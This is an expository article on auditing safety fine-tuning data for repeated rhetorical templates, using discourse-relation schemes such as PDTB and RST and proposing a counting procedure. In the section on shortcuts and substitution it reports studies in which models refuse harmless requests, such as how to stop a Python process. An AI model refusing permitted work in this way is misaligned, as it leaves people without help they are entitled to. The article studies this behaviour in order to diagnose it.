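# Auditing safety fine-tuning data for rhetorical templates that models may copy

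## What is a rhetorical template, and why look for one in safety training data?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on a large body of text, then train it further on a smaller set of examples of how an assistant should behave. Some of these examples concern safety and show the assistant declining a harmful request, correcting a mistake or reasoning about an ethical question. A rhetorical template is a recurring sequence of discourse moves, such as apology, refusal, reason and alternative offer, that stays the same while the topic changes. If many safety examples share one template, a model might learn the sequence but little of the moral reasoning that should go with it.

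Two invented refusals illustrate a rhetorical template. The first answers a user who wants to open a neighbour's front door without a key, and the second answers one who wants a sick note in a doctor's name.

> I understand that waiting outside is frustrating, but I can't explain how to open a door that isn't yours. Going in without permission could frighten someone, and it is usually a crime. A message to your neighbour may get you in sooner.

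> I understand that losing a day's pay is frustrating, but I can't write a note in a doctor's name. A forged signature could get you fired, and it would mislead your employer. A clinic may be able to issue a real note today.

Each answer acknowledges a feeling, declines, gives a reason and offers an alternative, and this sequence is the template. (Linguists call the link in "I understand..., but" a concession.) The moral content is what must differ between the answers for both to be right: who would be harmed, how, and which fact would reverse the verdict. If the door turned out to be the user's own, the first refusal would be a mistake, however well phrased.

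A single sentence can mix template wording with wording specific to the request, and even the reason given for a refusal can be part of the template. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides a refusal into a refusal statement, the short formula that declines, and a rationale, which explains why. The paper uses two rationales for a request about making counterfeit money. One opens with "Counterfeiting money is illegal", the other with "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal", and both go on to warn of serious consequences. The second would fit almost any request that a model should decline.

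### How the examples reach the model

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model prompts with example answers and adjust it to make those answers more probable. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write the quantity that training reduces as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the example answer and π the model's probability for that answer. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so "I understand that" enters the sum on the same terms as the words about a forged signature. An opening that recurs in every example gets a push in the same direction each time. A reason specific to forgery gets one only when forgery comes up.

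Preference optimization usually follows. Its data are pairs of answers to one prompt, of which raters chose one and rejected the other. Developers can train a reward model on the pairs, a separate model that gives any answer a score *r*. Under the usual assumption, the probability that the chosen answer *y<sub>w</sub>* beats the rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>* is

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

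where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They then train the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and works on the pairs directly. Either way only the difference between the two answers matters. A phrase common to both largely cancels out, while a phrase more frequent in the chosen answers can gain value even if no rater cared about it.

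Safety examples come in several kinds. Refusal data pair a harmful request with an answer that declines it, as in the counterfeiting case. Kim and Kim found that most refusals in the public set they drew from followed one format, a refusal statement and then a rationale. Correction data pair a false claim with an answer that corrects it. For example, a user might write that antibiotics cure flu, and the answer would explain that flu is a viral infection and antibiotics act on bacteria. Such data counter sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user against the evidence. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that an evaluator who scores surface agreement may confuse being polite to a user with endorsing a false premise.

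Ethics data contain moral questions, such as whether to report a friend who cheated on an exam, with worked answers. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes one form, in which the answers follow a written constitution that encodes a chosen ethical perspective.

### Why templates would accumulate

A small group of writers with a house style will produce answers with the same structure. The clearest record of this comes from a general instruction dataset with little safety content. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 examples for *LIMA* and wrote the answers to 200 of them themselves. They aimed for a uniform tone, and many of their answers acknowledge the question before answering it. They filtered the examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange by length and removed any written in the first person. They also split into two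 groups so that different people would write the training and test prompts, but the groups had talked beforehand, and their shared assumptions were still visible in the data.

Written guidelines would have the same effect on a larger staff. If they tell writers to acknowledge the user's worry before declining, every refusal begins with the same step, whoever writes it. Constitutional AI, in which a model produces critiques or preferences based on principles that people wrote, reduces the work of human annotators, but as Ulurmak and Kurban point out, people still make choices in the process.

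Answers can also come from other models. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, examined data from a late stage of pretraining for Olmo 3, an open model with public training data. They found that 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples began with "Okay". A large group of human writers would be unlikely to choose the same first word that often.

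Models can pick up subtler habits than an opening word in the same way. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same small Llama 3 model on each of two datasets and had GPT-4o label its answers to contested questions as supporting, neutral or opposing. One dataset, WildChat, consists of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5. Training on it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Training on the other dataset, Alpaca, raised it by 0.01. The researchers think the difference likely arose because GPT-3.5 tends to give neutral answers in the style of a refusal. The labels record only the position an answer takes, so they can't be used to tell whether the model learned a neutral opinion or a way to avoid giving an opinion.

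### Copying, shortcut and substitution

The worry about templates bundles together several claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next.

Copying means that the model uses the template more often after training. To test for it, a researcher counts how often the template appears in answers to the same prompts before and after training, and ideally compares the result with a second model trained on the same requests but with reworded answers. Copying is not a defect in itself, since a model can reuse a template and still answer well.

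A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the right training output without being the reason it is right. The shortcut claim is that models learn to associate the template with such features of the prompt. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. The request is wrong because it is deceptive, but the prompt also contains "Can you help me" and "create a video", and training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal.

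To test for the effect, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts so that only the harmless parts remained. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts. After fine-tuning on only harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of them, and with ordinary instructions mixed in, it still refused 71%. In that mixed condition, the rate fell to 45% for the paraphrases furthest from the original wording, as one would expect if similarity to the training prompts caused the refusals. One weakness is that the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they would have missed refusals worded differently.

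*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) connects false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request, to earlier findings that text classifiers rely on surface cues such as vocabulary. Grammar can also be a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib (2025) found that models learn to associate a subject area with the sentence patterns common in it, and that this association sometimes overrides a prompt's meaning. Testing for such shortcuts therefore requires prompts whose cues and meaning conflict: harmless requests in suspicious wording, and harmful ones in innocent wording.

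Substitution is the claim that the model learns the template without the judgment the template should express. It is the most serious claim and the hardest to establish. Such a model produces the acknowledgement, the reason and the alternative, but it would produce them just as well if its verdict were wrong. Counting templates cannot show this, and neither can a good score on familiar cases, where following the template and using good judgment lead to the same answer. The test needs cases in which a morally relevant fact changes but the wording hardly does.

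Mathematics offers a useful analogy because its answers can be checked. Wang and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a response and let a base model, one with no fine-tuning, write the rest. When the response began with "Problem", accuracy was 6.3%, even though the model's internal states had moved closer to those for a group of training texts about reasoning. One such response restated the task, announced a "Fine-grained rationale" and listed steps, but never calculated anything. The researchers also began responses to safe and unsafe requests with "I'm sorry". The model then refused both kinds, including harmless requests such as how to stop a Python process. Because the researchers supplied the opening themselves, this result shows what follows a refusal formula, but not how often a model would produce one by mistake.

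Form can also mislead the people and models that grade answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA model's answers to mathematics questions more often, even though many of them were wrong. Moral arguments have no answer key, so a grader is more likely to make this kind of error, and the error is much harder to catch.

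### When a template helps

Templates can also improve a model's answers. Zhou and colleagues report that their acknowledge-then-answer format generally improved performance in preliminary experiments, and they guess that it helps the model work in steps. Wang and colleagues have firmer evidence. They raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on a mathematics test from 42% to 78% by starting the response with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". Phrases about checking the work appeared in 97% of those responses, compared with 5% of responses that began with "To".

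The word helps because of what it is paired with in the training data. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of the training data and retrained the model, accuracy after the opening "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. A template that reliably precedes careful work can therefore help produce it. The same could be true of a refusal that always names the person at risk, provided the training examples name the right person.

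However, uniform safety data can also weaken safety training. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models on four safety sets, ranging from a fixed template to deliberately varied styles. Models trained on the more uniform sets levelled off at lower rates of safe answers. They also lost their safety faster in later training, even when that training used ordinary, harmless instructions. The researchers say these results are consistent with their theory of fine-tuning, but they could not directly measure the theory's central quantities in models of this size.

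### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The suspicion that fine-tuning teaches style more than content goes back to LIMA, which called it the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the training afterwards, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Their evidence was that just 1,000 fine-tuning examples were enough for a 65-billion-parameter model to give answers that human judges rated equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

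Only 13 of the examples concerned safety. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to answer unsafely when the intent was implicit. It may have learned what a refusal looks like without learning to judge when to refuse, but 13 examples may also have been too few.

Critics replied that on many tasks performance keeps improving well beyond a small number of examples, and nobody could settle the matter while "knowledge" and "format" had no exact meaning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, supplied a definition. The complexity of a task *T* at a target score δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches the score:

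$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}.$$

On this reading, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model lets a short program do many tasks that would otherwise need a long one. Nobody can compute the shortest length, so the researchers looked for short programs that work and treated their lengths as upper bounds. A program of 4,358 bits, a little over half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on school mathematics, where none of the pretrained models they tested had scored above 30% unaided.

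Neither version of the hypothesis shows that values are superficial. The restatement covers mathematics, translation and instruction following, tasks where people can agree on a score, and it uses "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety, as a footnote explains. A short program can also encode more than style, since half a kilobyte is enough for a tone of voice and for a rule against helping one person defraud another. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) infers from the hypothesis that models acquire their values in pretraining and that later training can displace them. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that the evidence does not establish that post-training affects only style.

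Bhatia and colleagues come closer to measuring values, since they track the positions that a model takes. SFT changed those positions early and sometimes by a lot. Preference optimization on a standard dataset then changed them little, with DPO shifting no stance probability by more than 0.13 across abortion, immigration and climate change. The chosen and rejected answers in such data expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers built pairs that differed in values, preference training did change the model's stances. Fine-tuning can therefore alter the positions a model takes as well as how it sounds. But a stance doesn't show how the model reached it, which could be by weighing reasons or by repeating the kind of sentence that usually ends in that stance.

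## How do linguists label concession, contrast and reformulation?

Two refusals can follow the same template and share almost no words, so an auditor who searches only for stock phrases will miss part of the repetition. Linguists use a more general unit, the discourse relation, which is the link in meaning between two stretches of text. For example, the relation between a claim and the reason for it is the same whether the writer signals it with "because", "since" or no connective.

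The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) is the main English collection of labelled relations. Its annotators labelled relations in *Wall Street Journal* articles, and its third version, PDTB-3, came out in 2019 with more than 53,000 of them.

### From connective to sense

PDTB annotators first look for a connective from a list, such as "because" in "She stayed at home because she was ill". They then mark the two stretches of text that the connective links, called its arguments, which here are "She stayed at home" and "she was ill". Last, they choose a sense for the relation, in this case a reason. *How compatible are our discourse annotation frameworks?* (Demberg, Torabi Asr and Scholman, 2017) describes this procedure for version 2 of the PDTB, and version 3 keeps the same basic steps.

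Many relations have no connective. For "She stayed at home. She was ill", annotators insert the connective that fits best, again "because", and label the relation it would express. Linguists call such a relation implicit. If a connective would sound redundant because a phrase such as "for this important reason" already expresses the relation, annotators mark that phrase instead. If no relation seems to fit, they record whether the two sentences mention the same person or thing.

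A connective narrows the possible senses but does not determine which one applies. Xiang and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, give examples in which "since" marks a time, a cause, or both. When two connectives appear together, each gets its own label. In *Sample annotation of explicit relations*, from LDC, the consortium that distributes the corpus, a sentence about small businesses begins "But then they wake up to a nightmare". "But" is labeled as a concession and "then" as a sequence in time.

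Arguments contain only as much text as the relation needs. Suppose a refusal reads "I understand that you are worried, but I can't help with that. It is illegal." The second sentence gives a reason for "I can't help with that", so the argument includes that clause but not the acknowledgement before it.

Annotators name the two arguments Arg1 and Arg2. PDTB-3 numbers them in the order they appear in the text, except that a subordinate clause is always Arg2 (Prasad, Webber and Lee, 2018, *Discourse Annotation in the PDTB*). The refusal is therefore in Arg2 in "I understand your worry, but I can't help", but in Arg1 in "Although I understand your worry, I can't help". The labels for these two sentences differ in direction, but an audit should count them together.

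The senses form a hierarchy with three levels. At the top are four broad classes: Temporal, Contingency (causes, conditions and purposes), Comparison and Expansion. The second level divides each class into senses such as Contrast or Condition. The third level records only direction, so it exists only for asymmetric senses. A sense *R* is symmetric if swapping its arguments leaves the meaning unchanged:

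$$R(\mathrm{Arg1}, \mathrm{Arg2}) \iff R(\mathrm{Arg2}, \mathrm{Arg1}).$$

Long and Webber (2023) explain in *Facilitating Contrastive Learning of Discourse Relational Senses by Exploiting the Hierarchy* that PDTB-3 annotators could choose only senses at the end points of the hierarchy, so they could not use the general label "Comparison" when unsure. Contrast is an end point, but Concession is divided further.

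### Concession, Contrast, Equivalence and Substitution

Concession and Contrast both belong to the Comparison class. *The Analysis of Synonymy and Antonymy in Discourse Relations* (Reig-Alamillo, Morales-González and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the difference. Concession applies when one argument leads the reader to expect a consequence that the other denies, as in "It rained; the streets are dry". Contrast applies when the text highlights at least two differences between the arguments. The paper's example is cold weather in New York and warm weather in Mexico City, where the place and the temperature differ but neither fact makes the other surprising.

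Equivalence and Substitution belong to the Expansion class. Equivalence holds when both arguments describe the same situation in different terms, so it is the closest PDTB sense to reformulation. Level-of-detail holds when one argument describes the situation more fully than the other. The PDTB-2 label for this sense was Restatement, so an auditor who treats older counts of "Restatement" as counts of reformulation will include many sentences that add detail.

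Substitution holds when one argument replaces an alternative that the other rejects. Its label in PDTB-2 was Chosen alternative. Prasad and colleagues give the example of a railing whose purpose is "to contain a vehicle and not to provide a scenic view". This is corrective contrast, in the reverse of the more familiar order "not X, but Y". Corrective contrast therefore falls outside both Contrast and the broader Comparison class, so an audit that counted only Contrast would miss it.

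Substitution can also occur without "not" or "but". Long and Webber quote a passage that dismisses comparing Japanese with American culture as irrelevant and continues, "The key is how a manager from one culture can motivate employees from another." Annotators labelled it Substitution. Two other passages with similar "key" sentences reject nothing, and annotators labelled them Level-of-detail. A search for the word "key" would have found all three without distinguishing between the two labels.

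PDTB-2 generally required arguments to be clauses or sentences. PDTB-3 added about 13,000 relations within sentences, including some 5,800 between joined verb phrases, but the new contexts do not include joined noun phrases. So an auditor who followed the scheme strictly could count "The aim is not to punish you but to protect her" and skip "This is not a punishment but a protection". A study of templates has no reason to treat these sentences differently, so the audit's guidelines should extend Substitution to noun phrases.

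Plain questions help separate these senses. For *QADiscourse*, Pyatkin, Klein and colleagues (2020) trained 11 crowd workers to express relations within a sentence as questions and answers. "Despite what?" identifies a concession, "What is contrasted with?" a contrast and "Instead of what?" a substitution. Their list has no question for Equivalence, and they left out several Expansion senses because these usually add no new information to ask about.

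Their counts also give a rough idea of how common these relations are in ordinary informative prose. Of 16,613 question-and-answer pairs on sentences from Wikipedia and Wikinews, 477 concerned concession, 317 contrast and 105 substitution. If one in ten relations in a safety dataset were substitutions, that share would be unusually high, though a fair comparison would require labelling both datasets the same way.

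#### When the relation concerns an act of speech

Some relations concern the act of saying something. In "Are you hungry? Because there is soup", the second part gives a reason for asking the question, not a cause of hunger. PDTB-3 marks such cases with a speech-act feature on the relevant argument. Prasad and colleagues illustrate the concessive variant with "He spends his days sketching passers-by, or trying to", where "or trying to" takes back some of the preceding assertion. A separate feature marks beliefs. For example, a writer may believe that a deadline could be extended again because it "has been extended once", though the first extension doesn't cause another.

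The speech-act feature matters in safety data because refusing is a speech act. The reason given in a refusal usually justifies declining, even when it is phrased as the cause of an inability ("I can't").

### Trees and graphs

PDTB annotation produces a list of linked pairs, and parts of a text can remain outside every relation. Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) instead requires a single tree over the whole text. Annotators first divide the text into elementary units, mostly clauses. They then join neighbouring units with a relation to form a larger unit, and repeat this until one unit covers the whole text.

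RST annotators also decide which part of each relation matters more to the writer's purpose. They can seldom judge this without the surrounding text. They call the central part the nucleus and the supporting part the satellite, but some relations, such as Contrast, join two nuclei. The main English collection, the RST Discourse Treebank, has 72 relation labels in 16 classes. It includes relations that the PDTB treats separately, such as attribution, which links "he said" to what he said.

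In a refusal, an RST tree could show that three sentences of reasons together support the decision to decline. The PDTB would record only links between neighbours. RST is therefore better suited to finding a template that spans a whole answer, but annotators must make more judgements, and a mistake about one link can affect the structure above it.

Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT) starts from meaning and builds a graph of relations. *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025) includes two English dialogue collections in this style. Their relations can join one speaker's words to another's, with labels for question-answer pairs and acknowledgements. SDRT also has a correction label, which could link a user's false claim to the assistant's reply. That link would help show whether a correction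 was needed, because labels within the reply alone would not show whether "not X" answered something the user had written.

The PDTB method is probably the most practical of the three for counting short, recurring moves. It ties each label to a connective that is either in the text or inserted by the annotator, and auditors can apply it to two sentences without first agreeing on the structure of the whole answer.

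### A refusal and an ethical answer, labelled

Suppose a user whose sister has become withdrawn asks for help reading the sister's private messages. An invented refusal in six sentences might run:

> I understand that you are worried about your sister, but I can't help you read her messages. She has not agreed to it. In other words, you would be spying on her. It might not be hard to do, but it could end her trust in you. What matters here is not whether you mean well, but whether she has a say. You could tell her what you have noticed and ask how she is.

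The table applies the PDTB-3 senses to it, with inserted connectives in brackets.

| Arguments | Connective | Likely label | Another reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand…" / "I can't help…" | but | Concession | Concession with the speech-act feature |
| "I can't help…" / "She has not agreed…" | [because] | Reason | Reason with the speech-act feature |
| "She has not agreed…" / "you would be spying…" | in other words | Equivalence | Equivalence, plus an implicit Result |
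| "you would be spying…" / "It might not be hard…" | [and] | Conjunction | Result |
| "It might not be hard…" / "it could end her trust…" | but | Concession | Contrast |
| "It might not be hard…" / "What matters here…" | [in short] | Level-of-detail | Conjunction |
| "whether you mean well" / "whether she has a say" | not… but | Substitution | No obvious alternative |
| "What matters here…" / "You could tell her…" | [so] | Result | Substitution, with "instead" |
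| "tell her…" / "ask how she is" | and | Conjunction | Conjunction, plus an implicit time sequence |

Some of these disagreements hardly matter to an audit. The opening sentence leads the reader to expect that someone who understands the worry will help. One annotator may attribute that expectation to the understanding itself, and another to the conciliatory act of expressing it. Both choose a form of Concession, so an auditor can merge the two variants without losing anything.

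"In other words" is harder to label. It signals Equivalence, but "spying" adds a judgment that "has not agreed" lacks, and a reader could easily insert "so" before the reformulation. An auditor who treated reformulations as padding would set aside the refusal's main moral claim.

Two sentences in the refusal contain "not" followed by "but", and a simple text search would count both as corrective contrast. Only the sentence about meaning well rejects one alternative and replaces it with another. In "It might not be hard to do, but it could end her trust in you", the writer grants that the task may be easy and then denies that this makes it harmless. A reader can answer "Despite what?" but not "Instead of what?", which suggests concession. An annotator could still choose Contrast because the sentence sets low effort beside a serious consequence.

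The final suggestion relates most closely to the refusal at the start, because it offers talking to her as an alternative to reading her messages. But the PDTB labels implicit relations only between neighbouring sentences or within one sentence, so the annotator has to relate the suggestion to the sentence about having a say. The annotator can plausibly insert "so" between those two sentences, but this hides the fact that the writer is offering an alternative. If the writer had begun the suggestion with "Instead", annotators could have used an earlier sentence, such as the refusal, as the first argument. An audit that looks for offers of alternatives will need a label for them in addition to the PDTB senses.

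Ethical answers raise a different difficulty. Suppose a user has noticed that a colleague overcharged a client, and asks whether to keep quiet about it:

> Loyalty to a colleague matters. The client, though, is paying for a mistake she can't see. Keeping quiet would protect him at her expense. If he corrects the bill today, you don't need to report him.

The word "though" could mark a concession, since loyalty leads one to expect silence and the client's position is a reason against it. But the answer never states the conclusion "you should keep quiet", so the annotator must infer it and then treat a reason against silence as denying that conclusion. An annotator unwilling to infer that much could choose Contrast, since the sentences present two people with different claims. Moral deliberation often weighs considerations this way before reaching a verdict, so Concession and Contrast are likely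 to be especially hard to separate in ethics data.

Annotators could also disagree about the next link. They could read "Keeping quiet would protect him at her expense" as a result of the client's position and insert "so", or as a restatement of it and insert "in other words". Before the last sentence, they could insert "however" and label the relation a Concession, or label it a Contrast between a colleague who stays silent and one who puts things right. Within that sentence, "if" clearly marks a Condition, and its clause is Arg2 even though it comes first.

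That condition is also the most important moral statement in the answer, because it names a fact that changes what the user should do. If the writer had written "If he buys you lunch" instead, the relation would still be a Condition, and every other label could stay the same. Auditors can therefore use discourse labels to show that two answers have the same structure, but they need a separate reading to judge whether the reasons are good.

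### How far annotators agree

Even trained annotators often disagree when no connective marks the relation. Prasad, Forbes Riley and Lee (2017), in *Towards Full Text Shallow Discourse Relation Annotation*, studied implicit relations across paragraph breaks in the PDTB and reached 62% agreement between annotators. These relations are probably harder to label than most, so the figure should not be taken as an estimate for discourse labelling in general. It is still relevant to safety data because assistants often put the refusal, the reasons and the alternatives in separate paragraphs.

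Contrast and Concession are persistently confused because they share connectives, above all "but", and the wording of the arguments is little help. Reig-Alamillo and colleagues cite a small earlier study that found conceptual opposites, such as "cold" and "warm", in only 16% of implicit contrasts and 5.2% of explicit ones. Annotators have to decide whether the first argument creates an expectation, which depends on what they know and assume about the world.

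The PDTB-3 developers dealt with part of the problem by revising the guidelines. The ISLRN language resource registry's entry *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0* (2019) records that the new version standardized certain pairwise decisions, including the choice between Contrast and Concession. The developers also dropped the subtypes of Contrast, which were rare or gave annotators trouble. An audit needs its own written rule for the remaining cases. A sensible one would be to choose Concession whenever the annotator can state the denied expectation in a sentence, and to record that sentence so that others can check it.

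Frameworks also don't always agree with each other. Annotators labelled some of the same *Wall Street Journal* articles under both PDTB-2 and RST, which gave Demberg and colleagues a rare chance to compare the results directly. They aligned the two sets of arguments and checked whether the labels matched as theorists had proposed. The labels matched reasonably well for explicit relations but poorly for implicit ones. Some differences arose because the two schemes divide a text differently. A count of concessions from an RST analysis is therefore not interchangeable with a PDTB count, even though both schemes use the word "concession".

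Less expert annotators can do useful work if the task suits them. Pyatkin and colleagues mention earlier researchers who thought crowd workers could not produce high-quality sense labels and proposed asking them to insert connectives instead. The workers in Pyatkin and colleagues' own study used questions and went through two rounds of training with personal feedback. For the test data, a third worker settled each sentence. An audit could adopt this arrangement and keep the connective or question as a record of why an annotator chose a label.

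### How well programs label relations

Labelling a hundred thousand refusals by hand is too slow, so an auditor will want a program to do it. The broadest recent test of such programs is DISRPT, a recurring competition in discourse analysis. The 2025 competition used 39 datasets in 16 languages, drawn from six frameworks, with a common set of 17 relation labels. Each team could enter one model per task, with at most 4 billion parameters.

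The winning relation classifier was DeDisCo, a fine-tuned version of the small language model Qwen3. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a mean accuracy of 71.28% across the datasets in *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*, and the organizers obtained 71.19% when they reran the system. The best system of 2023 reached 62.36%, but it had to choose from a much larger set of labels, so not all of the difference reflects progress.

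Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of text. DeDisCo labelled 83.54% of relations correctly in the English PDTB and 73.09% in the RST Discourse Treebank, both of which consist of newspaper articles. Comparing two other English corpora, GUM and GENTLE, shows how accuracy changes on unfamiliar writing. Annotators labelled both in PDTB style and in an extended form of RST. DeDisCo was trained on examples from GUM, which covers many genres, and scored 73.48% and 76.50% on it under the two schemes. It had no training examples from GENTLE, which covers other genres, and its scores fell to 67.30% and 68.30%. Refusals and ethical advice would also be unfamiliar, so an auditor should expect results closer to those for GENTLE than to the PDTB score.

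These figures also assume help that an auditor would not have. In the classification task, the program receives two stretches of text that people have already marked as related, and DeDisCo also used the direction of the relation as an input. On raw text, a program must find the connectives and arguments for itself. Braud and colleagues report results for finding connectives in plain text as F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of the program's finds that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of true cases that it finds:

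$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

On GENTLE, the system with the best average in this task had a precision of 90.56% and a recall of 82.40%, for an F1 of 86.29. It therefore missed more than one connective in six, before counting any errors in labelling sense. These averages don't give the accuracy for concession or substitution in particular, which an auditor would need to correct the counts for labelling error.

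Alternatively, an auditor can describe the labels in a prompt to a general-purpose language model. In the 2025 competition, a team from Concordia University tried this with Claude Opus 4, giving it either no examples or a few. It did clearly worse than small models the team had fine-tuned for the task. Claude Opus 4 is now an old model, so that ranking may no longer hold. An auditor would do better to test a current model on a few hundred hand-labelled answers from the dataset being audited.

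To fit many annotation schemes into 17 shared classes, the DISRPT organizers put PDTB Substitution and SDRT Correction in the same class as ordinary Contrast. A classifier trained on these labels would not separate "not X, but Y" from a remark that one city is cold and another warm, even if it labeled every example correctly. The DISRPT files also keep each relation's original name beside the shared label, so an auditor who needs this distinction can retrain the classifier on the original PDTB-3 senses and keep Substitution as a separate class.

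## How can a dataset be audited for templates?

All refusals decline and most give a reason, so some resemblance between them is unavoidable. An audit therefore has to separate the repetition that comes with the task from the repetition that a dataset's writers or models added, then test whether the added repetition affects a model trained on the data. The procedure proposed below combines existing methods, which researchers developed mostly on essays, summaries, empathic replies and sentence pairs. It is untested as a whole.

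1. Sample answers separately from each source (a team of writers, a particular model) and each answer type (refusal, correction, ethical advice).
2. Divide each answer into arguments and label the relations between them.
3. Write each answer as a sequence of relation labels.
4. Count the sequences that recur.
5. Compare the counts with those for human answers and for non-safety answers on the same topics.
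6. Test whether the sequences predict refusing or complying among answers of similar length.
7. Retrain a model on answers with the form changed and the content fixed.

Steps 1 to 6 describe the data. Only retraining can show an effect on a model, but it is expensive, so an auditor can use the first six steps to decide which templates are worth testing that way.

### From answers to sequences

An auditor needs separate counts for each source, answer type and topic, because a pooled count can hide differences between them. If one model wrote 80% of a dataset's refusals, the most common sequence would probably be that model's habit, and the auditor would learn little about the refusals that people wrote. With 500 answers from each combination of source and answer type, the auditor could estimate the share that follow a template to within about 4.4 percentage points when that share is near 50%,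 which is enough to detect a strong template. Shaib recommends varied syntax within each subject area, since a dataset can look varied overall while all its medical answers share the same structure.

The closest precedent for turning answers into sequences is *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026). The study assigned a letter to each tactic used in replies to people who wanted emotional support, such as P for paraphrasing what the person wrote and V for validating their feelings. It then searched the strings of letters with regular expressions, which are patterns that can match many different strings. For example, [PV]+ matches any unbroken run of the two letters, such as V or PVPV. The study looked for patterns that occurred in many responses and covered much of each one.

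The researchers tested their templates on a second set of responses, because some patterns that are adjusted until they fit will fit only by accident. One template matched 71.9% of GPT-4o's responses in that set and covered about half the text of those it matched. It matched only 11.7% of the human responses.

The same method works with discourse relations. If C stands for concession, R for reason, J for conjunction and A for an offered alternative, the refusals about the neighbour's door and the sick note, quoted at the start, both become CRJA. The expression CRJ*A, in which the star allows any number of Js, also matches refusals that give one reason or five. Relations can nest, so the auditor needs a fixed rule for ordering them, such as by the position of the connective.

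Some sequences will recur because their relations are common. To account for this, the auditor can shuffle the labels within each answer and recount the sequences, repeating the process many times. If CRJA occurs in 300 real refusals but in only about 40 after shuffling, the order itself is conventional.

Whole sequences are also fragile, since one extra sentence turns CRJA into a different sequence. Counting transitions between neighbouring moves is less sensitive to such changes. *Argument Collapse* (2026) does this for human and model essays on the same topics. In its *New York Times* collection, a passage of support led to more support in 50.5% of human transitions and 36.0% of model transitions. It led to a proposal in 12.3% of human transitions and 29.4% of model transitions. A similar count for refusals could show how often a reason leads to another reason and how often it leads straight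 to an alternative.

### What existing measures catch and miss

Measures of shared wording are a poor guide to shared structure. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) found that in emotional-support conversations, models repeated discourse moves from one turn to the next at nearly twice the human rate. Standard measures of overlapping words and similar meaning did not detect this repetition. Researchers have proposed at least four ways to measure more abstract patterns, but each would miss part of what matters in a refusal.

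#### Syntactic templates

In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) define a template as a subsequence of *f(T)* that occurs at least τ times, where *T* is a sequence of tokens and *f* is a function that replaces them with something more general. Their *f* replaces each token with its part of speech, and they searched for patterns of four to eight of these tags. The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun.

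Repetition can be measured in three ways. The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template. Templates per token is the average number of templates divided by the average number of words. The compression ratio is the size of the tag sequence divided by its compressed size, and it is higher for repetitive sequences because they compress more.

Calculating more than one of these measures is useful because longer texts have more chances to contain a template. For movie reviews, 98.2% of GPT-4o's summaries and 46.4% of the human ones contained a six-tag template, but the rates per word were almost equal, at 0.041 and 0.040. Some other models were still well above the human rate per word, including Llama 3 at 0.151.

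Part-of-speech patterns would pick up fixed phrasing inside a sentence, such as "I'm not able to help with", but they are too short to connect an acknowledgement in the first sentence with an alternative in the last. The tag set also gives "and" and "but" the same tag, so the patterns can't distinguish adding a point from conceding one. However, the definition leaves *f* open, so an auditor can make *f* return discourse relations and keep the three measures.

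#### Discourse motifs

A motif is a small piece of a larger graph. *Threads of Subtlety* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced discourse motifs as a way to tell human-written from machine-written text, and *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) describes how to count them. A program builds an RST tree for each text, and the researchers treat the tree as a graph with relation labels on its edges. They count how often each motif occurs and divide by the number of edges, so that length alone doesn't raise a text's score.

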